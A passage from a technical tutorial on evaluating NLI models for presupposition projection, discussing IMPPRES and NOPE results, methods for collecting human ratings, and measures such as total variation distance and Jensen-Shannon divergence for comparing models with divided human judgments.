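| Embedded question | "Sue learned why Candice testified" | "Candice testified" | mostly entailment |
| Change-of-state verb | "The cat escaped" | "The cat used to be captive" | unreliable |
| Cleft, uniqueness | "It is Sandra who disliked Veronica" | "Exactly one person disliked Veronica" | almost never entailment |
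| "Both" | "Both flowers that bloomed died" | "Exactly two flowers bloomed" | almost never entailment |
| "All" with a number | "All six roses that bloomed died" | "Exactly six roses bloomed" | almost never entailment |

The word "exactly" is a likelier cause of the near-total failure on numbers than ignorance of what "both" means. Jeretič and colleagues suspected that the people who wrote MultiNLI had used "exactly" mostly in neutral hypotheses, and that BERT had therefore learned to associate the word with that label. Parrish and colleagues later found evidence for this with two stronger classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Both did extremely badly on the number items in IMPPRES, generally answering "neutral" if the hypothesis contained "exactly". They were almost perfect on the number items in NOPE, whose hypotheses leave the word out ("There are two protagonists in the room"). People may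 hesitate over "exactly" too, so "neutral" may not be the wrong answer.

After filtering, BERT labelled at least 80 percent of the embedded presuppositions as entailments in each of the four embedding environments. It was also the only model that reliably labelled the negated presupposition as a contradiction, doing so more than 90 percent of the time. InferSent rarely predicted that a presupposition projects. The bag-of-words model scored at least 90 percent, higher than BERT.

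BERT's 80 percent score is weak evidence of how well it handles verbs like "escape". The filter removes every pair whose plain version the model got wrong, so it removed nearly all the number items and many of the change-of-state items. The score comes mostly from items with "only", clefts, possessives and embedded questions. Of these, only the embedded questions depend on a verb, such as "learn" or "know".

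Every model did worst on the neutral hypotheses, and none reliably beat chance on pairs like "Did Jo's cat go?" with "Amy has a cat". How serious this is depends on which wrong label a model gave. A model that answers "entailment" may have inferred only that somebody has a cat. One that answers "contradiction" may have detected the change of name and inferred that the cat can't belong to both people, which doesn't suggest that it fails to use the premise. A tester should therefore report the two wrong labels separately.

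### A high score without word order

Jeretič and colleagues found the bag-of-words result surprising. Their explanation is that much of projection does not depend on word order, because a trigger usually produces its presupposition wherever it stands in the sentence. A model that detects "only" and ignores everything around it will therefore often be right. They add that there are exceptions, which IMPPRES isn't designed to test.

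It is easy to construct sentences that contain the same words but have different presuppositions. "Jo's cat saw Amy" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and "Amy's cat saw Jo" presupposes that Amy has one. A bag-of-words model represents the two sentences identically, so it has to give both the same label for the hypothesis "Jo has a cat".

But word order can't be the whole explanation, because this model has a more basic limitation. According to the paper, it adds up the words of each sentence separately, places the two results side by side and passes them to a logistic regression. A logistic regression gives each label a score by multiplying every number in its input by a fixed weight and adding up the products. The model's preference for entailment over neutral is therefore a sum of two parts, f(premise) + g(hypothesis), and neither part depends on the other sentence. Consider four pairs:

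| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Required score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jo's cat yawned" | "Jo has a cat" | entailment | f(Jo) + g(Jo) > 0 |
| "Amy's cat yawned" | "Amy has a cat" | entailment | f(Amy) + g(Amy) > 0 |
| "Jo's cat yawned" | "Amy has a cat" | neutral | f(Jo) + g(Amy) < 0 |
| "Amy's cat yawned" | "Jo has a cat" | neutral | f(Amy) + g(Jo) < 0 |

Adding the first two lines gives f(Jo) + g(Jo) + f(Amy) + g(Amy) > 0. Adding the last two shows that the same sum is less than zero. No choice of weights can satisfy both, so the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong. It cannot check whether the cat's owner in the premise is the person in the hypothesis.

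The model's success on the target pairs therefore came from the labels it tends to associate with each sentence separately. For instance, it may tend to predict entailment for a short affirmative hypothesis such as "Jo has a cat" after almost any premise. Such a model is close to the imaginary one that ignores the premise, and it passes the filter for the same reason.

The 90 percent also covers only a small number of pairs. The model was at or below chance on the controls, so at most about a third of its target pairs can have remained after the first step. If 33 of 100 paradigms remain and the model gets 30 of them right, it scores 91 percent, although it passed all three steps in only 30 of the 100. A model that passes a third of the controls may also be passing them by luck. Jeretič and colleagues were more cautious in their implicature experiment, where they relied mainly on BERT's results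 because only BERT had passed the controls as a whole. Under that rule, they would have given little weight to the bag-of-words result on projection.

Parrish and colleagues had similar doubts about a bag-of-words model that they trained on a larger collection of NLI data. When they altered the hypotheses to no longer follow from the premises, the model lost far more accuracy than RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and they suspected that it had relied on words shared by the two sentences. Researchers have since altered IMPPRES items too, to test whether a model's answer depends on the trigger.

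The bag-of-words result shows that a model can score well on filtered IMPPRES items without representing projection. The same may not be true of BERT, which compares the two sentences word by word, passed the controls and labelled the contradictions correctly. But BERT failed on the neutral hypotheses, so its 80 percent is weaker evidence than it first appears. A stricter neutral item would use a name already in the premise, such as "Jo's cat saw Amy" paired with "Amy has a cat". A model would then have to identify the cat's owner and couldn't rely on detecting a name that is missing from the premise.

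### Where BERT's ability came from

None of the three classifiers was trained on IMPPRES. If BERT drew presupposition inferences, it had learned to do so from either MultiNLI or the ordinary text used in its earlier training. Jeretič and colleagues therefore had three expert annotators examine 200 random MultiNLI pairs. For each pair, they marked whether a presupposition or an implicature connected the two sentences, its type, and whether the trigger was embedded.

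Besides the 8 pairs with an agreed presupposition, only 3 had an agreed implicature. Only one of those 11 pairs, a possessive, was of a type that IMPPRES tests. Many more pairs, 22 percent of the development set, contain a word from the list of Williams and colleagues, such as "regret" or "stopped", but the label of such a pair can depend on something else.

The annotators disagreed a great deal. At least one of them marked a presupposition or an implicature in 42 percent of the pairs. Jeretič and colleagues judged that only about half of these, 23 presuppositions and 19 implicatures, could have helped a model learn such inferences. In 27 cases the label would have been the same without the inference, and in 14 the annotator's tag did not match the inference.

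They concluded that BERT had probably combined two kinds of learning. Writers assume that their readers can work out what a sentence takes for granted, so ordinary text may contain traces of presupposition that a model can pick up. BERT then learned from MultiNLI what counts as an inference in general and extended this to presuppositions. InferSent's poor results fit this account, since it was exposed to large amounts of ordinary text only indirectly, through pretrained word representations. But InferSent also has a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of BERT's earlier training on ordinary text.

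The sample is also too small to show that MultiNLI has no useful examples. The annotators agreed on no change-of-state presupposition in 200 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, or some 6,500 examples across all of MultiNLI. A more direct test would be to remove the pairs with change-of-state verbs from MultiNLI, retrain BERT and see whether its score on those verbs falls.

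### The case for and against templates

Templates let the tester change one part of a sentence and keep the rest fixed. "The cat escaped" and "The cat didn't escape" differ only in the negation, so a change in the model's answer must come from the negation. Every target also has a control built from the same words, which is hard to arrange with sentences from newspapers or novels. And since the program can produce hundreds of paradigms, a result doesn't depend on the choice of a few words.

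The code is also public, so a tester can generate new pairs. This matters more now than in 2020 because the IMPPRES pairs and their labels have been online for years, and recent language models may have been trained on them.

The most obvious drawback is that many of the sentences are strange. Jeretič and colleagues themselves give the example "Sabrina only reveals this pasta". One of the sample premises on Hugging Face is "All ten guys that proved to boast might have been divorcing", with the hypothesis "There are exactly ten guys that proved to boast". If a model gets this pair wrong, the cause may be the strange sentence, the word "exactly" or the modal, and only the modal concerns projection.

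The regularity of templates makes them useful for testing but unsuitable for training. A classifier trained on IMPPRES could learn that a hypothesis with "used to be" and no change of subject is always an entailment, and then score well on new pairs from the same template without learning anything about "escape". Jeretič and colleagues therefore intended the dataset only for testing, and the released version has no training portion.

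A mistake in a template or in the vocabulary can also recur in many pairs. This probably explains the IMPPRES pair in which getting a job makes Gary unemployed, one of several faulty change-of-state items that Parrish and colleagues found. The filter gives some protection, because if a model interprets the sentence correctly and rejects the plain pair, the filter discards the embedded ones. But the model still loses a point on the plain pair, which accounts for some of the low scores on change-of-state verbs.

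The labels are a deeper problem, because they come from linguistic theory and no human rater checked them when the dataset appeared. This matters a lot for the targets but hardly at all for the controls, since nobody doubts that "The cat didn't escape" contradicts "The cat escaped". The target labels in IMPPRES rest on the assumption that a trigger always gives rise to its presupposition, but readers vary, as later human ratings of some of the items confirmed. Jeretič and colleagues did allow for such variation with implicatures, giving each pair one label for a strictly logical reader and another for a reader who draws the implicature. Presupposition pairs could be labeled the same way. "The cat didn't escape" with "The cat used to be captive" would be an entailment for a reader who still draws the presupposition under negation, and neutral for one who allows that the cat was never captive.

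The premises also have no context that could cancel a presupposition, so a model that projects every presupposition gets a perfect score on the pairs that measure projection. Parrish and colleagues saw signs of this problem in RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which were almost perfect on the embedded questions in IMPPRES but did worse on those in NOPE, where the surrounding text sometimes cancels the presupposition. Later studies, including one by Azin and colleagues, have compared models with human ratings of the same sentences, which can also reveal a model that projects too much.

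## Collecting human judgments and scoring a model against them

The labels in IMPPRES record what linguistic theory predicts for a sentence such as "The cat didn't escape". A tester has to ask readers what they infer from it, and their answers depend on the wording of the question, the answer format and the choice of raters. The tester then needs a score that distinguishes a model that agrees with readers from one that projects every presupposition.

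### What to ask

After a rater reads "Theo didn't stop smoking", the tester can ask whether it must be true that Theo used to smoke, how likely it is that he did, or whether the speaker is certain that he did.

The question "Must it be true?" tests for strict entailment. A careful rater may answer no even if they would assume in conversation that Theo had smoked, so a low score on this question doesn't show that readers fail to draw the inference.

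Parrish and colleagues asked raters "How likely is it?", which fits the looser standard of NLI, and told them to rely on the text and on "your background knowledge about how the world works". That instruction brings in prior plausibility, meaning how likely the hypothesis would seem without the premise. Let t be the probability that a rater takes the presupposition from the trigger, and b the probability that the rater would otherwise give to the hypothesis. The likelihood rating is then roughly t + (1 − t) × b. If t is 0.5, a presupposition that a student has a smartphone (b = 0.9) gets a rating of 0.95, and a presupposition that he has a Rolex (b = 0.1) gets 0.55, even though raters are equally likely to take either presupposition from the trigger. A rater who ignored the trigger would still give the smartphone 0.9.

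Azin and colleagues saw this happen with their if-sentences. When the if-clause was unrelated to the possession, people's ratings closely followed how common the possession is. The remedy is to have a separate group rate the hypotheses without the trigger sentences, then either choose hypotheses of middling plausibility or include these baseline ratings in the analysis. Azin and colleagues had thirty people rate 120 statements in a preliminary study of this kind and used the results to select items for the main study.

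Asking raters whether a speaker is certain of something measures how committed they think the speaker is to it. In *How Projective is Projective Content?*, Tonhauser, Beaver and Degen (2018) asked raters to imagine overhearing a question at a party, such as "Was Martha's new car, a BMW, expensive?" The raters then moved a slider between "no" and "yes" to show whether the speaker was certain that the car was a BMW. This is close to Stalnaker's idea of presupposition as a speaker's attitude, but it isn't quite what an NLI label expresses, because a listener can conclude that a speaker believes something without believing it too (Degen and Tonhauser, 2025, *Projection inferences*). Azin and colleagues narrowed that gap by telling raters to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable. A slider left in the middle is also ambiguous, because the rater may think that the speaker is fairly sure,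 or may not know whether the speaker is sure.

The likelihood question is the best of the three for comparing human judgments with an NLI model's, provided the tester also collects the baseline. A prompted model should get the same wording as the raters. The certainty question is better for studying projection itself, though prior plausibility also affects the answers to it.

### Labels or a slider

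If people answer with the same three labels as a classifier, their answers can be compared directly with its output, but the labels hide differences in strength. Tonhauser and colleagues tested nine kinds of trigger in their first experiment. The median certainty rating was close to the maximum for all nine, but the averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. A majority vote over three labels would probably have shown no difference between the triggers.

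People use sliders differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, used a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" and rescaled each rater's answers within a batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This was harmless for their purpose, comparing raters on the same pair. It would be a mistake in a batch where nearly every hypothesis follows from its premise, because a rater's "definitely true" would end up near the middle of the scale. A batch needs enough false and undecided fillers to prevent this.

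The label a slider position receives depends on the chosen cut-offs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski divided the slider into three equal parts, so a mark four fifths of the way along counted as entailment. Parrish and colleagues fitted cut-offs to each rater, and their cut-off for entailment averaged 93.5 out of 100, so the same mark would usually count as neutral. New raters and a new response format can also change a model's score. On about 100 MultiNLI pairs, BERT agreed with 81.8 percent of the original labels but only 68.7 percent of the majority labels that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski derived from their sliders. Testers should publish the raw ratings so that others can try different cut-offs.

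Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also gave raters a box to tick if a sentence made no sense. This option is especially useful for template sentences such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta".

### How many raters, and which ones

Parrish and colleagues collected five ratings per item, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked fifty people about each pair. Five ratings may not reflect the majority view if readers are divided. If 60 percent of all readers would label a pair as entailment and the rest as neutral, a majority vote among five raters would come out as neutral 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 25 raters would still do so 15 percent of the time.

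More raters per item usually means fewer items. With money for 5,000 judgments, a tester could have five people rate each of 1,000 items or fifty people rate each of 100. The larger set is better for estimating an overall projection rate, since it covers more verbs and situations. The 2026 paper *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites a related result that, under certain assumptions, labelling more items is better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. But a tester who wants to know how readers divide on each item needs the smaller set with fifty raters per item.

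Some raters don't pay attention, and fillers with obvious answers help identify them. In the experiments of Tonhauser and colleagues, the fillers were plain questions such as "Is Richie a stuntman?", whose speaker clearly isn't certain that he is. The average certainty rating for these was 0.07 in the first experiment, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 221 participants because their filler averages were more than three standard deviations above the group's. Parrish and colleagues first screened out 43 of 150 applicants with a short test. They then added five MultiNLI pairs to each task, dropped 15 people who got fewer than 70 percent of these right, and collected replacement ratings.

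Pavlick and Kwiatkowski instead removed 14 people whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's ratings of the same pairs. This is riskier in a study of presupposition, because someone who consistently allows for cancellation will disagree with the others on the target items and look just like someone who clicks at random. It is safer to judge raters on the filler items alone, by a rule fixed in advance.

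The tester also has to decide whether one person should see both "Theo stopped smoking" and "Theo didn't stop smoking". Showing both cancels out differences in how people use the slider and lets the tester see whether a person's answer changed. But it also gives away the purpose of the test, and the rater may answer the second with the first in mind. Earlier answers do influence later ones. In the second experiment of Tonhauser and colleagues, people rated both the speaker's certainty and whether the speaker was asking about the content, and the link between the two ratings was almost twice as strong among people who rated certainty first. A good compromise is to make two lists, each with the plain version of half the items and the negated version of the other half. Each person then rates both kinds of sentence without seeing the same item twice.

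### What moves the judgments

Triggers differ in strength. In Tonhauser and colleagues' first experiment, which placed the triggers in questions, average certainty was 0.96 for "be annoyed", 0.86 for "discover" and 0.76 for "only". "Stop" was about as strong as "discover" and slightly weaker than "know". In a second experiment with twelve clause-embedding verbs, "realize", "notice" and "be aware" were strong, while "reveal", "confess" and "establish" were clearly weaker. "Discover" scored 0.85 this time, so the method gives stable results. Projection in questions does not neatly divide factive verbs from other clause-embedding verbs, and *Projection variation* extended this finding to negation, if-clauses and modals.

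These differences only partly match the division into soft and hard triggers. Tonhauser and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by E. Allyn Smith and Kathleen Currie Hall in which the cleft, supposedly a hard trigger, was slightly weaker than "win" and "know". Clefts worked well as a check on raters in the study by Parrish and colleagues, but a tester shouldn't exclude people based only on their judgments of clefts.

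In the first experiment, about a third of the raters treated all nine triggers as highly projective, while the others' ratings varied more by trigger.

Prior beliefs explain some of this variation. Degen and Tonhauser (2021), in *Prior Beliefs Modulate Projection*, combined 20 clauses, such as "Julian dances salsa", with 20 clause-embedding verbs and put the combinations in questions. Each clause came with one of two facts, such as that Julian is Cuban or that he is German. They analysed ratings from 286 people, who judged how likely the clause was given the fact and how certain the person asking the question was that the clause was true. The more favourable fact raised the likelihood rating by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the certainty rating by 0.14. In a second experiment, separate groups did the two tasks so that neither could influence the other, and the increases were 0.54 and 0.18.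 In the first experiment, a rater's own likelihood rating predicted that rater's certainty rating better than the group average did. Two raters can therefore disagree about an item because their prior beliefs differ.

The evidence is less clear for aspectual verbs. Degen and Tonhauser describe a master's thesis by Lorson that compared "Did James stop working as a plumber?" with the same question about Linda and found no effect of the gender stereotype. They also describe a study by Taylor Mahler that did find an effect under negation, with sentences such as "Ben doesn't know that Obama improved the American economy". People took the speaker to be more committed to the claim about Obama at a meeting of College Democrats than at one of College Republicans. The verb "stop" may not be the reason for the different results, because the two studies differ in several ways, and a name may be a weaker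 hint than a stated fact.

Degen and Tonhauser (2025) found an effect of prior beliefs for each of the same 20 verbs, including "think" and "pretend", which don't normally presuppose their complements. Part of the effect may therefore be unrelated to presupposition, since listeners may expect speakers to believe likely things whatever verb they use.

Experiments have shown that prosody (stress and intonation) also changes how strongly people take a speaker to be committed to the truth of an embedded clause. In "Does Cole know that Julian dances salsa?", stress on "know" suggests that the question is about Cole, while stress on "salsa" suggests that it may be about Julian's dancing. According to Degen and Tonhauser, the inference that Julian dances salsa is stronger when the question is about what Cole knows. This pattern held for 14 of the 20 verbs in the first of their 2025 experiments,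 but it was reversed for "think" and "pretend". A recording would fix the stress for human raters but give them information that a text model doesn't have. A written question just before the item, such as "What does Cole know about Julian?", gives the raters and the model the same hint.

### Disagreement that more ratings do not remove

If raters disagreed only because of carelessness, their answers would cluster around one true value, and collecting more answers would identify it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets. After exclusions, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For every pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest: a single bell curve, which represents one true answer plus random error, and a model that could combine several bell curves.

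The ratings for most pairs had a single peak. But for 20 percent of pairs, the description that allowed extra peaks found a second group of raters with more than a fifth of the weight. Allowing extra peaks also tended to predict the held-out ratings better, so the second peak was not an accident of the sample used for fitting. One pair with two peaks contained "confess that", and raters disagreed about whether a confession has to be true. Collecting more ratings for such a pair shows the two groups more clearly, while taking a majority vote discards the smaller one.

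Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected context to reduce disagreement, because raters who see only a sentence have to imagine the situation. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. Some raters saw only the original word and its replacement, some saw the two full sentences, and some saw a whole paragraph before the hypothesis. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could account for some of the spread, but tired raters should give scattered answers rather than answers that form two peaks. The evidence for separate peaks was stronger with sentences than with words, and did not change significantly between sentences and paragraphs.

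Context may still be useful in a presupposition test. Ordinary surrounding text gives readers more to interpret, but a tester can write a line that settles one relevant point, such as whether the speaker knows Theo. The experiment didn't try that kind of context.

### Formulas for the score

For each item, let p(k) be the share of raters who chose label k and q(k) the probability the model gives to k. N is the number of items, and Σ means a sum over items or over labels.

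| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | items where the model's label is the majority label ÷ N | how divided the raters were |
| Projection rate | "entailment" judgments on embedded triggers ÷ all judgments on them | errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6 Σ d² ÷ (N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's human and model ranks | ratings that are all too high or too low |
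| Mean absolute error | Σ abs(human mean rating − model rating) ÷ N | whether the model orders the items correctly |
| Total variation distance, per item | ½ Σ abs(p(k) − q(k)) | which label caused the mismatch |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, per item | ½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a), where a = ½(p + q) | the same |

KL(p‖a) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(k) log₂(p(k) ÷ a(k)). Some researchers apply it directly to the human and model distributions, but it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that any rater chose. The Jensen-Shannon version compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays between 0 and 1. The rank correlation formula assumes that no two items have the same rating.

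The projection rate describes one group of judgments, so the tester calculates it separately for the raters and the model and compares the two. Rank correlation and mean absolute error can favour different models, as they did in the study by Azin and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest average error, 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 7, but Qwen2.5-7B's ranking was closer to the human one. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest error, 1.90, because it rated nearly everything between 6 and 7. Its ranking still correlated with the human one at 0.26 when the items had a line of context.

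The tester also has to decide how to get the model's distribution. A classifier gives a probability for each label, but these probabilities reflect the model's confidence and not necessarily the division among readers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared BERT's probabilities with human ratings on 289 pairs where BERT had the majority label right. The cross-entropy was 0.37, when chance variation would have produced 0.03. With a prompted model, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to estimate how a hundred people would answer. These methods can give different distributions, so the tester has to report the method along with the divergence.

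### Two models with the same accuracy

In this invented example, five raters label each of four negated items, and none of them chooses contradiction. The last two columns give the probability each model assigns to entailment, with the remaining probability assigned to neutral.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Raters: entailment / neutral | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cellar door didn't open" | "The cellar door was closed just before then" | 5 / 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
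| "Theo didn't stop smoking" | "Theo used to smoke" | 4 / 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "Nora didn't realize that the office was locked" | "The office was locked" | 3 / 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "I don't know that the shop is open" | "The shop is open" | 1 / 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Model A gets the office item wrong and Model B gets the shop item wrong, so each has an accuracy of 75 percent. Both rank the four items in the same order as the raters, so each has a rank correlation of 1.

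The raters chose entailment in 13 of 20 judgments, a projection rate of 65 percent. Model A's rate is 50 percent (two of the four items), and Model B's is 100 percent.

Because there are only two labels, the total variation distance for each item is the gap between the two probabilities of entailment. For Model A the gaps are 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.075. For Model B they are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, an average of 0.20. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.020 for Model A and 0.060 for Model B. Model A narrowly missed an item that divided the raters. Model B projected a presupposition that four of the five raters rejected, and most of its divergence comes from that item.

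### The human ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can match their answers. A common benchmark is the share of individual ratings that match the majority label, which was 81.5 percent for Parrish and colleagues. This benchmark is inflated because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. On the item about Nora's office, three raters chose entailment and two chose neutral, so 60 percent match the majority. If the tester compares each rater with only the other four, the three who chose entailment face a two-to-two tie, and the two who chose neutral are outvoted three to one. If a tie counts as half a match, agreement falls to 30 percent.

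The other weakness is that the figure isn't a true ceiling, because a model that always predicts the majority label scores 100 percent on that item, higher than the average rater. The figure is still useful for showing how one typical person would do.

Splitting the raters gives a better estimate:

1. Divide the raters of each item at random into two halves.
2. Score one half against the other, using the same measure as for the model.
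3. Repeat this with many random divisions and average the results.
4. Score the model against one half as well, so that both comparisons involve the same amount of human noise.

The ceiling set by human agreement can change how a model's score is interpreted. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which covers a task unrelated to NLI, the total variation distance between the human labels and the combined labels of several models was 0.49. This is close to the distance between two groups of humans, which was 0.45 averaged over ten splits, but it would look poor without that comparison. The distance was 0.57 to 0.59 for single models and 0.75 for a randomized baseline.

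Five raters are too few for this method. In the invented example, splitting the raters into groups of two and three gives an average distance of 0.30, so both models would appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. With so few raters, even a perfect model would show some error. If 60 percent of all readers would choose entailment for the item about Nora, a model that gave it a probability of 0.6 would still be off by 0.17 on average when scored against five raters, compared with 0.04 against 100. Chance is a less likely explanation for Model B's error on the shop item. If 70 percent of readers would choose entailment, five raters would give at most one such answer only 3 percent of the time.

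A split-half correlation underestimates the reliability of the full group's averages because each half has only half the raters. The usual correction for a correlation r is 2r ÷ (1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.6, the corrected reliability is 0.75, and the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is the square root of that, about 0.87. Qwen's correlation of 0.38 in the study by Azin and colleagues would be well below that ceiling, but much closer to the ceiling if the halves had correlated at only 0.1.

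### Language models and divided readers

Recent studies of this kind mostly use ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset with 100 human labels per pair. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared those labels with the votes of nine language models on 1,000 pairs. The average total variation distance between the two was 0.19 on the third of the pairs where people agreed most, 0.26 on the middle third, and 0.35 on the third where people were most divided. The size of the panel explains only part of this, since nine votes drawn at random from an evenly divided population would be off by about 0.14. The paper's explanation is that the models tend to choose the same label where people split.

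*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text annotation in general, where models agreed least with a human coder on texts that also divided the humans. The paper attributes this mainly to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. That is reasonable when measuring agreement with one person, because nobody can reliably match a single coder on an ambiguous text, but it doesn't explain the ChaosNLI result. A model can match a 50–50 division by giving each label a probability of 0.5, so a large divergence on such a pair indicates a real difference from readers.

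Asking a model to predict how annotators will divide doesn't solve the problem. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a model's predictions of how the ChaosNLI annotators would answer had three times the error that sampling alone would cause. The model's stated confidence averaged more than 90 out of 100 and did not indicate which predictions were wrong.

Some methods do bring models closer to human judgments. *EVADE* (2025) had language models write explanations for the possible labels and then judge whether each explanation was valid. Discarding the weaker explanations generally moved the label distribution towards the human one, up to a validity threshold of about 0.8. Stricter thresholds moved it away again, perhaps because they removed the explanations behind minority answers. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) instead trains a model on ambiguous labels. It uses the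 Jensen-Shannon distance, which usually means the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the measure the same way.

The choice between total variation and Jensen-Shannon may matter less than the choice of items. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images. For each type of premise, the same model scored best on both measures. Every model was closer to the human distribution with text premises than with image premises.

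ChaosNLI can't show whether models match readers on presupposition, because many of its pairs come from MultiNLI, where presuppositions are rare. At the rate Jeretič and colleagues found there, 1,000 pairs would include about 40 with presuppositions, spread over many triggers and mostly without negation.

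## Testing negation on sentences from real text

"The cat didn't escape" has no surrounding text that could cancel its presupposition, but sentences in real text do. Parrish and colleagues used real text to build NOPE (Naturally-Occurring Presuppositions in English). It contains 1,279 passages from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, each made up of a sentence with a trigger and the two sentences before it.

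### Building the corpus

A program searched the larger corpus for triggers, using grammatical structure to find clefts and word lists to find verbs such as "melt". Six of the researchers, all with graduate training in formal linguistics, then read the results. They removed false matches such as "It is a multi-purpose bread", which begins like a cleft but only describes some bread. They also removed if-sentences and triggers inside the complement of another verb, because these are hard to negate cleanly. They kept 51.5 percent of the 2,482 passages. Because of these exclusions, triggers that are easy to negate are more common in NOPE than in ordinary use.

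The passages cover ten types of trigger. Six of these are change-of-state verbs, aspectual verbs, clause-embedding verbs, clefts, embedded questions and number words such as "both". The other four are:

- Comparatives: "Sandy is a bigger cat than Holly" presupposes that Holly is a cat.
- Implicative verbs: "Holly failed to escape her pet taxi" presupposes that she tried to.
- Verbs with "re-": "Holly re-entered the room" presupposes that she had entered it before.
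- Time clauses: "Lisa petted Tom's cat after she washed her hands" takes the hand-washing for granted.

For each passage, the researchers wrote out the presupposition and made a second version of the trigger sentence, usually by adding "not". For the 102 original sentences that were already negative, they removed the negation instead.

In the other 92 percent of passages, the negated sentence was made up, and its context comes from a text that said the opposite. One example is "A microsecond later, images from his exterior sensors didn't snap into focus". The opening words lead the reader to expect an event that then doesn't happen. Readers may lose confidence in a presupposition because the passage no longer makes sense, regardless of the trigger. NOPE's annotations mark the sentences that were originally negative, so a tester could check whether presuppositions survive more often in those.

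### From slider to label

The five raters of each pair rated likelihood on a slider from 0 ("impossible") to 100 ("certain"), with finer control near the two ends. No one could rate more than 15 percent of the dataset. Raters used the whole scale on the fillers, so their high ratings on the trigger items don't just reflect a habit of agreeing.

To compare these ratings with a classifier's output, Parrish and colleagues converted them into the three NLI labels, using separate thresholds for each rater. They set the threshold for entailment as follows:

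1. Take the filler pairs from MultiNLI whose official label is entailment or neutral, and keep the ratings above 50.
2. Give this rater's own ratings 50 times their normal weight, and include everyone else's at normal weight to prevent extreme results.
3. Choose the threshold that best separates the two labels.

They set the contradiction threshold the same way, using contradiction and neutral fillers with ratings below 50. The thresholds averaged 93.5 for entailment and 5.4 for contradiction. Ratings in between count as neutral, a range of about 88 points on a 100-point scale.

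Each pair received the label that a majority of its five raters chose. All five agreed on only 38.7 percent of pairs, compared with 58.2 percent in MultiNLI. The 5.1 percent of pairs with no majority label were unusable.

The high threshold means that a small loss of confidence can change the label. In this invented example, every rater has a threshold of 93.5:

| Premise | Five ratings | Average | Votes | Label |
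|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98, 97, 96, 95, 94 | 96.0 | 5 entailment | entailment |
| Negated | 96, 95, 93, 92, 91 | 93.4 | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | neutral |

The average fell by only 2.6 points, and all five raters still thought the presupposition was very likely true. A fall from 96 to 40 would change the label in the same way, but a fall from 90 to 10 would not change it, because both ratings are neutral. The labels therefore show how often readers stopped being nearly certain, which is more often than they stopped believing the presupposition.

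Chance also changes some labels, because five raters are a small panel. Suppose 80 percent of readers would choose entailment for both versions of an item and the rest would choose neutral. Two separate panels of five would then label the plain version entailment and the negated one neutral about 5 percent of the time. If only 60 percent would choose entailment, this would happen 22 percent of the time. In both cases, the opposite change would be equally common.

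### What negation did to readers' judgments

The table shows how often the majority label changed when the researchers negated the premise. "Lost" means the label went from entailment to neutral or contradiction, and "gained" means the reverse. All figures are percentages of items.

| Trigger | No change | Lost | Gained | Lost minus gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspectual verbs | 74.8 | 11.5 | 13.0 | −1.5 |
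| Change-of-state verbs | 73.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Clause-embedding verbs | 31.3 | 62.7 | 3.0 | 59.7 |
| Clefts | 88.3 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| Comparatives | 76.1 | 5.4 | 17.4 | −12.0 |
| Embedded questions | 82.1 | 12.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Implicative verbs | 70.0 | 7.1 | 21.4 | −14.3 |
| Number words | 95.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Verbs with "re-" | 78.6 | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Time clauses | 96.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

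The "no change" column isn't a projection rate, because it includes items that readers found neutral both times.

The last column is a rough correction for chance. If raters had treated the two versions alike, random changes would remove inferences about as often as they added them. For aspectual verbs, the two rates are nearly equal, so the 11.5 percent of lost inferences may be mostly noise. That fits the usual view that the presupposition of "Theo didn't stop smoking" projects reliably. For change-of-state verbs, the inference disappeared in 21 percent of items and appeared in 6 percent. In a sample of 100 items, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1 percent of the time. Negation seems to weaken some of these inferences, though poorly worded hypotheses could explain part of the effect.

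Cancellation was extremely uncommon for number words but not for clefts, although Parrish and colleagues describe it that way for both of these hard triggers. Readers lost the inference in 9.7 percent of the cleft items, close to the figure for aspectual verbs, a soft trigger.

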